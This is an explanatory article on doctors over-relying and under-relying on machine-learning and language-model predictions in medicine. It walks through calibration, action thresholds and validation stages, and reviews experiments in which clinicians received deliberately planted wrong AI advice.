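# Over-reliance on machine-learning predictions in medicine, and the case for using them first to generate hypotheses

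## What a medical prediction can and cannot tell a doctor

A medical prediction model is a formula or program, fitted to past data, that estimates something a doctor or researcher does not yet know, such as a diagnosis, a future outcome, or the biological effect of a drug or gene variant. Some are ordinary regression equations. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) mentions one that uses a few clinical and laboratory measurements to estimate the risk that a patient will need a permanent stoma after colon cancer surgery. Others use machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a much more flexible function to much more data. One of these estimates from a normal-looking electrocardiogram whether the patient has atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. *Research on machine learning-based clinical prediction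 models* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the literature on medical prediction models at nearly 250,000 publications by 2024.

Doctors over-rely on a machine-learning model when they follow output they should have rejected or checked, and under-rely on it when they ignore output that would have improved their decision. One proposed remedy for over-reliance is hypothesis-first use, in which researchers use a model's output to choose what to test, and no one uses it to decide a patient's care until it has passed those tests. The argument for this approach is based partly on arithmetic and partly on how doctors respond to advice from a machine.

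### Ranking, calibration and false alarms

Developers commonly report a model's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women whose data were not used to build it.

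The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91. But a doctor who believed the new numbers would steer even a woman at extremely high risk away from the more extensive cancer operation. The division would destroy calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 15% each, about 15 of them have the disease.

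In the 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues call the AUROC misleading for choosing between models, because it gives every cut-off equal weight, while doctors find some more relevant than others. Van Calster and colleagues deny that it is misleading, even for rare diseases, but accept that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful. On either view, a doctor cannot base a decision about an individual patient on an AUROC of 0.91.

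A doctor or chemist looking at a flagged case needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. In an invented example, a laboratory has 4,000 compounds, 40 of which work against some disease. Its model has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the compounds that work, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it leaves 95% of the others unflagged. The model would flag 36 compounds that work and 198 that don't, so its positive predictive value would be about 15%.

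| | Works | Does not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 198 | 234 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 3,762 | 3,766 |
| Total | 40 | 3,960 | 4,000 |

Of the 234 flagged compounds, 36 work, which is 15%. The model still performs reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.925 when its output is scored as yes or no, slightly above the ADNEX figure. The percentage is low because 99 in every 100 compounds do not work, so an error rate of only 5% among them produces 198 false flags, compared with 40 working compounds in the whole set. If 2,000 of the 4,000 compounds worked, the same model would flag 1,800 of those and 100 of the rest, and its positive predictive value would be 95%. Cabitza and colleagues give this dependence on prevalence as a reason to distrust such percentages once a model moves to a new setting.

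For the laboratory, 15% is excellent. The share of compounds that work has risen from 1% in the original collection to 15% on the new list, so the laboratory can expect one success for every six or seven compounds it tests. It also loses four working compounds, which are among the 3,766 left off the list. But for a patient whose doctor proposes to prescribe one of the 234, the same figure means that the drug will probably not work.

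### When a probability is high enough to act on

Let *p* be the probability that a prediction is true, *B* the benefit of acting on a true prediction and *H* the harm of acting on a false one. Acting has an expected gain of *pB* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*H*, so it is worth acting when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

*p*(*B* + *H*) > *H*

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) derive it in these steps in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, using the terms profit and loss. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer brought the idea into medicine in 1975.

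Suppose a wasted laboratory test costs one unit and finding a compound that works is worth 50. A compound is then worth testing if its chance of working is above 1/51, or about 2%. Before anyone ran the model, each compound had a 1% chance of working and was not worth testing. A compound the model flags has a 15% chance, so the laboratory should now test it. If a doctor gives a flagged compound to a patient and it does not work, it still has side effects and may take the place of a treatment that would have helped. If that harm is as large as the benefit of a drug that works, the threshold for prescribing is 50%, so the doctor should not prescribe the compound whether or not the model has flagged it.

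Net benefit totals this over the whole list by subtracting the number of false positives, multiplied by *H*/*B*, from the number of true positives. It is 36 − 198/50, or about 32, for the laboratory and 36 − 198, or −162, for treatment. Treating nobody would have a net benefit of zero.

A 15% risk can be high enough to justify treatment. In this example, it is high enough once the benefit exceeds the harm by a factor of 5.5, as it does in many medical decisions. The usual threshold for ADNEX is 10%, because the benefit of extensive surgery for a malignant tumour is assumed to be nine times the harm of the same surgery for a benign one. A woman with a 15% risk is above that threshold. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for this decision, so the choice depends partly on values. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes the two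 extremes: doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it kills quickly, but want near-certainty before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

Surgeons also know roughly what their operation does to a woman with a malignant ovarian tumour and to a woman with a benign one, whereas nobody knows *H* or *B* for the flagged compound, which no patient has ever taken. Without those values, nobody can calculate the threshold. That seems a better reason for testing the compound first than the 15% is.

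### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it, can keep a doctor from weighing a prediction properly. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers first described this bias in aviation. It leads to errors of commission, in which the user follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

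Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced errors of both omission and commission in one experiment. They gave 120 senior medical students nine prescribing tasks on a simulated hospital system and planted one dangerous prescription in each. In some tasks, an alert correctly flagged the dangerous drug. In others, the system flagged a safe drug instead, so students could err by prescribing the dangerous drug (omission) or by refusing to prescribe the safe one (commission). Without alerts, students missed the planted error in 49% of tasks. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%, while incorrect alerts raised it to 78%.

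Doctors can also rely too little on AI predictions. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, participants who started with the wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one only 10% of the time.

Experimenters usually count any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance, which is convenient but a bit too strict for practice. A surgeon who operates on a tumour with a well-calibrated 15% risk of cancer and finds it benign has followed a prediction that turned out false, but has done nothing wrong. Here, over-reliance means failing to reject or check a prediction when the doctor had reason to do so.

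### The argument for testing first

The hypothesis-first argument can now go into premises.

1. A model's accuracy in its developers' data does not guarantee its accuracy elsewhere.
2. Where true cases are rare, most of what even an accurate model flags is false (198 of the 234 compounds).
3. Acting on a prediction is justified only if its probability of being true exceeds *H* / (*H* + *B*).
4. For a new prediction, the threshold for running a test is usually far below the threshold for treating a patient (2% against 50% in the example).
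5. Doctors who receive a false prediction will not reliably recognise it as false.
6. Tests can sort true predictions from false ones at a cost smaller than the harm they prevent.

A new prediction should first help decide what to test. It should guide care only after tests have raised its probability above the threshold for treatment and shown that acting on it benefits patients.

The first three premises are close to textbook statistics. The fourth has exceptions, such as the ovarian case, so it needs the word "usually". Most of the dispute is about the last two, which concern what doctors can catch and what testing costs.

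### The stages of validation

The word "tests" can mean several different things. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out six stages for models that would help choose heart-rhythm drugs, and their order makes sense for most clinical models.

1. Internal testing. Developers score the model on patients from the same population that supplied the training data, for instance by holding some back. This can expose a model that has fitted the accidents of its training set. It cannot show how the model would do in another hospital.
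2. External validation. Researchers fix the model and test it on patients from another place or time. Here they find out whether the ranking and the calibration survive a change of population, equipment or prevalence. Cabitza and colleagues complain that many studies test on held-out or slightly later patients from much the same population, and they advise reading performance figures without rigorous external validation as upper bounds.
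3. Silent evaluation. A hospital runs the model on live patients and hides its output from those who treat them. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists what this measures: missing data, delays, drift and how often alerts would fire. One example is an NHS evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, in which neither radiologists nor other clinicians saw the AI's findings. Practice is uneven, though. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports a review that found huge variation in how teams run silent trials and a lack of clear guidelines.
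4. Experiments with users. Clinicians see the output, on simulated cases or under close supervision. Only at this point can anyone observe automation bias, the neglect of good advice, or a screen that nobody has time to read.
5. Trials of patient outcomes. Investigators randomly assign patients, doctors or hospitals to care with the model or care without it. The trial measures clinical utility: whether using the model improves patients' outcomes compared with not using it.
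6. Monitoring. Hospitals keep checking after adoption, because diseases, tests and treatments change and a model that was accurate can stop being so.

Teams seldom reach the fifth stage. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for public evidence on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial and three to a study of outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. The search would miss evidence that companies keep private, but doctors cannot use that evidence either.

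Sachs, Sjölander and Gabriel (2019) argue in *Aim for clinical utility, not just predictive accuracy* that even a highly accurate model needs an outcome trial. Their example is Oncotype DX, a 21-gene score for the risk that breast cancer will return. Doctors use it to decide whether a woman needs chemotherapy on top of hormonal therapy. An early study found that the effect of chemotherapy differed with the score. A later trial gave hormonal therapy alone to low-risk women and both treatments to high-risk women, and randomised only those in between, for whom hormonal therapy alone proved no worse. So by 2019 no trial had directly compared even this well-studied rule with the standard care it was meant to improve on. A risk estimate also differs from a prediction under intervention, which estimates what would happen to a patient if doctors gave or withheld a stated treatment.

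Predicted drug effects need extra stages of testing before any patient trial. The first is wet-lab validation, which tests a computer prediction by experiment on molecules, cells, tissue or animals. Cell experiments can show whether a compound has the predicted effect. Animal studies can show whether it reaches the right tissue and whether the required dose is toxic to the animal. Early human studies then give small numbers of people carefully chosen doses to find out how the body handles the drug and how the drug affects the body, and until then any estimate of *H* is mostly guesswork.

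Suppose the laboratory tests all 234 compounds in a cell experiment that also has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, with errors unrelated to the model's. About 32 of the 36 working compounds would pass, and so would about 10 of the 198 others. This one stage would raise the share of working compounds on the list from 15% to 77%. The true gain would be smaller, because real experiments are rarely so independent of the data behind a model, and many compounds that work in a dish fail in people.

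### Two rival views

Doctors can catch a model's errors, but incorrect predictions can also mislead them. Many people think supervised use can begin earlier than this, because a doctor knows things about the patient that the model was never given and is responsible for the decision anyway. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of 74 papers from several fields, gives this view some support, noting that most research finds better overall performance with decision support than without it. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls the supervising clinician the "final filter" and says that this arrangement at its best combines the efficiency of AI with human judgment. But AHRQ also doubts that people review machine output consistently, especially when the machine is nearly always right and their attention slackens. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness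 of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies.

To filter the 234 compounds so that the share that work reaches a 50% threshold, a doctor would have to reject 162 of the 198 that do not work and keep all 36 that do. No bedside examination could do that, since nothing about the patient shows whether an untried compound works. The students in the prescribing experiment could check the output much more easily, because they had a drug reference one click away and a warning that the alerts were sometimes wrong. Many still followed the incorrect alerts, though this was a simulation and experienced doctors may do better. The case for early supervised use seems strong only where the doctor has an independent way to check the output and the time to do it.

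The other rival view is that delay denies patients a benefit. If a tool works, everyone treated during the years of validation goes without it, and those patients matter as much as the ones a bad tool would harm. The action threshold also applies to the tool as a whole. Let *q* be the probability that the tool does good, *G* the good it would do in a year, and *D* the damage it would do in a year if it turned out harmful. Using the tool during validation is better than withholding it when *q* exceeds *D* / (*D* + *G*). Someone who thinks most medical AI works will want to start soon, and can cite *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, in which Han, Acosta and colleagues found positive primary results in 70 of 86 trials.

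That 81% is probably too high an estimate of *q* for a new tool, because developers take their more promising tools to trial and, as Abulibdeh and colleagues note, negative findings are seldom published. In their own sample, 28 of the 34 registered trials used diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate as the main endpoint, so a positive result would not have shown that patients did better. The objection still has force, especially for the sickest patients. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that withholding treatment harms a severely ill patient more than a mildly ill one, which lowers the threshold. If no other treatment exists, a drug that fails doesn't take the place of one that might have worked, so *H* includes only its side effects.

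## Experiments in which doctors received wrong AI advice

The fifth premise of the hypothesis-first argument is that doctors who receive a false prediction will not reliably recognise it as false. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately give doctors wrong advice and count how many follow it. The results appear to support this premise, but they need careful interpretation because several of the experiments had no comparison group that worked without advice. Other researchers have found that doctors also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct advice from a machine.

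### Wrong grades on mammograms

The standard reference is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in Cologne, published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

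| Readers' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the suggestions were correct, experience made almost no difference. The very experienced readers did clearly better than the others only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then they graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. A department that judged its radiologists only on cases its system got right would not find out which of them could still grade correctly when it is wrong.

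The experiment probably exaggerates the damage. No patient depended on the readings, and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would produce. At an error rate of 30%, the very experienced readers would grade about 11 more mammograms in every 100 incorrectly. At 3%, they would grade about one more incorrectly. That calculation assumes that readers would not trust a system more if it erred so rarely, but they might well do so. A radiologist who has just seen 97 good suggestions out of 100 has more reason to accept the next one than a radiologist who has seen 70. Dratsch and colleagues used only one error rate, so their data can't show whether the increase in trust would outweigh the reduction in errors.

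They also compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, but didn't compare either with unaided reading. In contrast, Taib and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten NHS breast-screening readers as they examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than a screening service would encounter.

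Expertise gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI flagged harmless variants of the anatomy. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false flags in view. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experts may have done worse in Cologne because a BI-RADS grade sums up a whole examination, whereas an expert can check a flagged stretch of artery directly. But 30 readings per group may be too few to show a small effect on the experts here.

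Doctors accept wrong machine readings in ordinary practice too. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants they did not need. These clinicians were still much better at catching errors than the radiologists in Cologne. Doctors who doubt a computer's reading of an electrocardiogram can check the tracing themselves.

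### Is the machine to blame?

A large language model, a program trained on text to answer questions in prose, gives a doctor much more to read than a grade or a flag. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of how far physicians defer to one such model, ChatGPT-4o. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what these models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore the model's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

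In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians given flawed advice also ranked the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the errors did not affect performance in the other three, they lowered the diagnostic reasoning score by about 28 percentage points in the cases that contained them.

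Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. A misleading referral letter would also lower a doctor's score, and nobody would call that automation bias.

They are right about what the trial can establish. Both groups had advice from the same model, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of the good advice that the other group received. Separating these effects would have required a third group that worked without advice. Testing whether it matters that advice comes from a machine would have required a fourth group, given the same planted errors word for word but told they came from a human colleague. If that group had done as badly as the one that believed it was reading ChatGPT, the результат would have suggested that doctors have a problem with advice in general.

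Gaube and colleagues made roughly this comparison in *Do as AI say* (2021). They gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount either way. The experiment ran on a website with only eight cases, and the sample leaned towards less experienced physicians. It is still the nearest thing to the missing control group, and its result supports the objection.

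The objection that doctors may follow bad advice from any source doesn't refute the fifth premise, which is only that doctors fail to catch some false predictions. The effect on the patient is the same whether the doctor trusted a machine in particular or would have trusted anyone. The objection does matter for remedies, because if doctors follow bad advice from every source, a course on the weaknesses of AI addresses the wrong problem. A mistake in a widely sold model can also mislead more doctors than one consultant's mistake, because it can reach every hospital that uses the model.

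### Learning from patients who recover anyway

Someone who favours early use can reasonably reply that doctors may accept a false prediction at first, but they see what happens to their patients. If a model predicts that a drug will work in one group and not in another, and both groups do equally well, doctors should notice.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, in which an AI gave wrong advice. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because recovery depended on the treatment, regardless of the label, in the first experiment, and the treatment had no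 effect in the second. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | AI label | Recovered if treated | Recovered if untreated | Share that physicians treated | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High sensitivity | 70% | 20% | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Low sensitivity | 70% | 20% | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
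| 2 | High sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Low sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the label shifted the share of patients treated by a little over 0.9 standard deviations and the ratings by about 0.7. In the first, the average physician in the low-sensitivity group left about ten more patients untreated than the average physician in the other group. The drug would have raised each of those ten patients' chance of recovery from 20% to 70%, so the labels led to about five fewer recoveries per physician.

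Physicians in the second experiment could have found that the drug did nothing, contrary to the labels, by counting the recoveries shown on screen. The average physician left about 19 low-sensitivity patients untreated, and about 13 of them would have recovered, the same proportion as among the treated.

The ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are close to 70%, the share of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps many physicians rated how often patients got better on the drug without subtracting how often they got better without it. If so, part of the error in the second experiment came from the common mistake of reading a good outcome after treatment as an effect of treatment, which has nothing to do with AI. But that mistake cannot explain the gap between the labels, because treated patients recovered equally often under both.

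The physicians also weakened their own evidence by acting on the labels. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three high-sensitivity patients untreated, too few to show what the drug added in that group. This seems to me the strongest reason in the study to test the labels before acting on them.

A hospital that gave a drug only to predicted responders would have the same problem, however many patients it treated. A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance among both predicted responders and predicted non-responders, so treated and untreated patients can be compared within each group.

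The study is limited because Vinas and colleagues recruited through an online panel, relied on participants' word that they were doctors, and had no group that saw the same patients without AI labels. In 2025, they had found the same pattern among ordinary internet users who saw labels that were not attributed to an AI, which again suggests that the effect does not depend on AI. They also concede that deferring to a classification may be sensible when the disease is unknown and nobody has said whether the system is validated. Physicians might have weighed the recoveries more heavily if the instructions had called the AI experimental. Using a new model first to generate hypotheses would mean calling it experimental, but these experiments did not test the effect of doing so.

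Another group of clinicians received more explicit feedback but still often accepted wrong advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject AI advice on 21 short cases. After each case, participants learned whether the advice had been correct and won or lost points. They accepted 374 of 748 incorrect recommendations (50%), although they reported trusting these less, and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). They had unusually good reason to be suspicious, because 11 of every 21 recommendations were wrong.

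These rates give a rough idea of how well clinicians can filter out wrong predictions. Suppose clinicians who accept 84% of correct predictions and 50% of incorrect ones reviewed the 234 flagged compounds from the earlier example. They would keep about 30 of the 36 that work and 99 of the 198 that do not, raising the share that work from 15% to 23%. The cell experiment in that example raised it to 77%. The 23% figure probably overstates how well clinicians would do, since they would know far less about an untried compound than about the common complaints in the study.

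### Explanations, training and warnings

Explaining a model's predictions might help doctors tell good advice from bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with hospital clinicians in 13 US states, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. The radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope reported the main results in *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy to 75.9%, and adding explanations raised it to 77.4%. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations it was 63.9%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

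Unlike the Pakistani trial, this experiment had an unaided baseline, and clinicians did 11.3 points worse with biased predictions than with none. In an accompanying editorial, Khera and colleagues expected time pressure to make such errors worse in practice, where a doctor who overrides a system may also take a legal risk.

An AI's explanations can do more harm to people who cannot evaluate them. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions from images with AI help. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and by 14.6% with the answer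 alone. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

Correct explanations did not obviously help the physicians either. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant. Their confidence did match their accuracy more closely with explanations. Neither account gives confidence intervals, so performance described as "held steady" could have fallen modestly. Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence. This would also fit the results for the aneurysm readers.

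Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Asking doctors to answer first is therefore an easy precaution, but it has limits. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered every question alone before they saw anything from the AI. The system, CORA, then showed an answer and cited passages from guidelines, textbooks or case reports, and the physicians rated whether these passages supported the answer.

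When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who saw support kept it in only 8 of 23 (35%, confidence interval 17% to 53%). When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted the correct answer 77% of the time if they saw support in the citations, compared with 34% if they did not.

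Chanda and colleagues did not randomise physicians to good or bad citations, so physicians' decisions may have partly shaped how they rated the citations. A physician already inclined to switch may read a vague passage as support. A similar effect could explain a result in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026). When physicians preferred the visible reasoning of GPT-o3, a language model, they ranked its final answer first in 153 of 265 cases. When they rejected the reasoning, they ranked the answer first in one of 50. Doctors clearly use explanations and citations to decide whether to believe an answer, but wrong answers can also come with convincing explanations and citations.

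Training is popular but has not been tested much. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken the AI course, and the planted errors still worsened their performance. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course reduced the harm, if at all. Gaube and colleagues propose a calibration phase in which new users work through cases selected to expose a system's strengths and weaknesses. Participants in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues received feedback that was a crude version of this, and they still accepted half of the wrong advice.

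Warnings attached to individual answers have produced the most promising result so far. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases with or without a "nudge". Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Physicians who received it scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

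The interval includes anything from a trivial benefit to one as large as the loss in the earlier trial. The label "nudge" may also be misleading, because the ratings and colours gave the physicians new information about which answers were doubtful. This information came from averaging the judgments of three other language models from different families. The physicians may have become more critical, or they may have just deferred to those models. Including a group with randomly assigned colours could have distinguished between these explanations.

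The method also may not work as well on a model's natural mistakes. There is no particular reason for the other three models to make an error that researchers inserted into ChatGPT's answer. But if ChatGPT errs because a patient's presentation is misleading or the medical literature is wrong, the others may make the same error and show a green light.

### Correct advice that doctors ignore

Experiments that give doctors wrong AI advice can detect over-reliance, but they provide little evidence about the harm doctors do by rejecting good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this tendency to reject good advice algorithmic aversion. In a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, for example, dermatologists switched to a correct AI answer only 10% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues found that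 radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight.

A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues suggests the potential loss is large. They randomised 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases with conventional resources, either alone or with GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who used it gained almost nothing from a model that outperformed them. They may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not measure why.

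The same physicians both over-relied and under-relied on CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with CORA, as they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. From the published counts, CORA was right in about 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it. If they had accepted its answer every time it was right and they were wrong, and never given up a correct answer, they would have reached 94%. They under-relied more often than they over-relied, failing to adopt 61 correct answers and abandoning their own correct answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times.

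Those were multiple-choice questions, where a wrong answer loses a mark. In a clinic, the 17 could matter more than the 61 if acting on a wrong diagnosis does more harm than delaying a correct one. In an emergency, delay could easily do more harm, and the 61 would then matter more.

Other trials found that physicians do take good advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain and asked four questions about risk, triage and treatment. The physicians could change their answers after seeing or consulting GPT-4's advice. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% when the actor was a white man and from 63% to 80% when the actor was a Black woman. At first, only 12% had chosen the correct answer, which was to give full-dose aspirin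 and send the patient to the emergency department.

That gain is encouraging, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison on one case, so some physicians might have improved just by thinking again. GPT-4 also received a text summary that described a subtle finding on the electrocardiogram, which physicians had to spot for themselves. When Goh and colleagues repeated the prompts in 2024, the updated system sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of the emergency department, as 62% of the physicians had done before they saw any advice. A hospital that had validated the 2023 version would not have known that its advice could change.

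*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two further randomised trials in which AI helped physicians. In one, physicians with GPT-4 managed written cases better but took longer. In the other, by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own view. Physicians with AI did not automatically beat the AI alone in either trial.

Doctors may also behave differently when they use a tool in their ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot in real consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at identifying from the doctors' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot. The researchers took this as evidence that the doctors had not copied its content. This is reassuring about copying, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial does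 not show what the doctors would have done with bad advice. Similar notes also do not show whether patients did better, which requires trials that measure outcomes.

Whether over-reliance outweighs the help depends on how often a model is wrong. Let *w* be the share of its advice that is wrong, *G* the gain in doctors' accuracy when the advice is right, and *L* the loss when it is wrong. Showing doctors the advice improves their accuracy overall when

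(1 − *w*)*G* > *wL*

*w* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives rough values for *G* and *L* if we assume that its standard predictions were all right and its biased ones all wrong. Without explanations, *G* was 2.9 points and *L* was 11.3, so the advice would help as long as fewer than about 20% of predictions were wrong. With explanations, *G* was 4.4 and *L* was 9.1, so the limit would be about 33%. These figures are very uncertain, and the calculation treats every mistake as equally serious.

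A hospital can therefore tolerate a good deal of over-reliance on a model that errs in 5% of cases, provided it knows that the rate holds among its own patients. It can find this out through external validation and silent evaluation, but not from doctors looking at one prediction at a time. For the fifth premise, this means that hospitals need not withhold a model with a known, low error rate because doctors fail to catch its errors, but for the same reason they should not rely on doctors to make up for an unmeasured error rate.

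### Loss of skill

Doctors' ability to catch errors may change as they get used to AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the video image while the endoscopist works. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). AI can raise this rate; in one randomised trial of 685 patients, it was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without.

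Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. All 19 endoscopists were experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after statistical adjustment for other factors.

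The endoscopists may have come to rely on the prompts and searched less carefully without them. But nobody randomised the patients or the endoscopists. Once AI was available, the centres may have used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate among the rest without any loss of skill. The season or the mix of patients could also have changed, and three months is too short to show whether a real decline would last. A better test would randomly assign endoscopists to work with AI or without it for some months, then have both groups examine comparable patients without AI.

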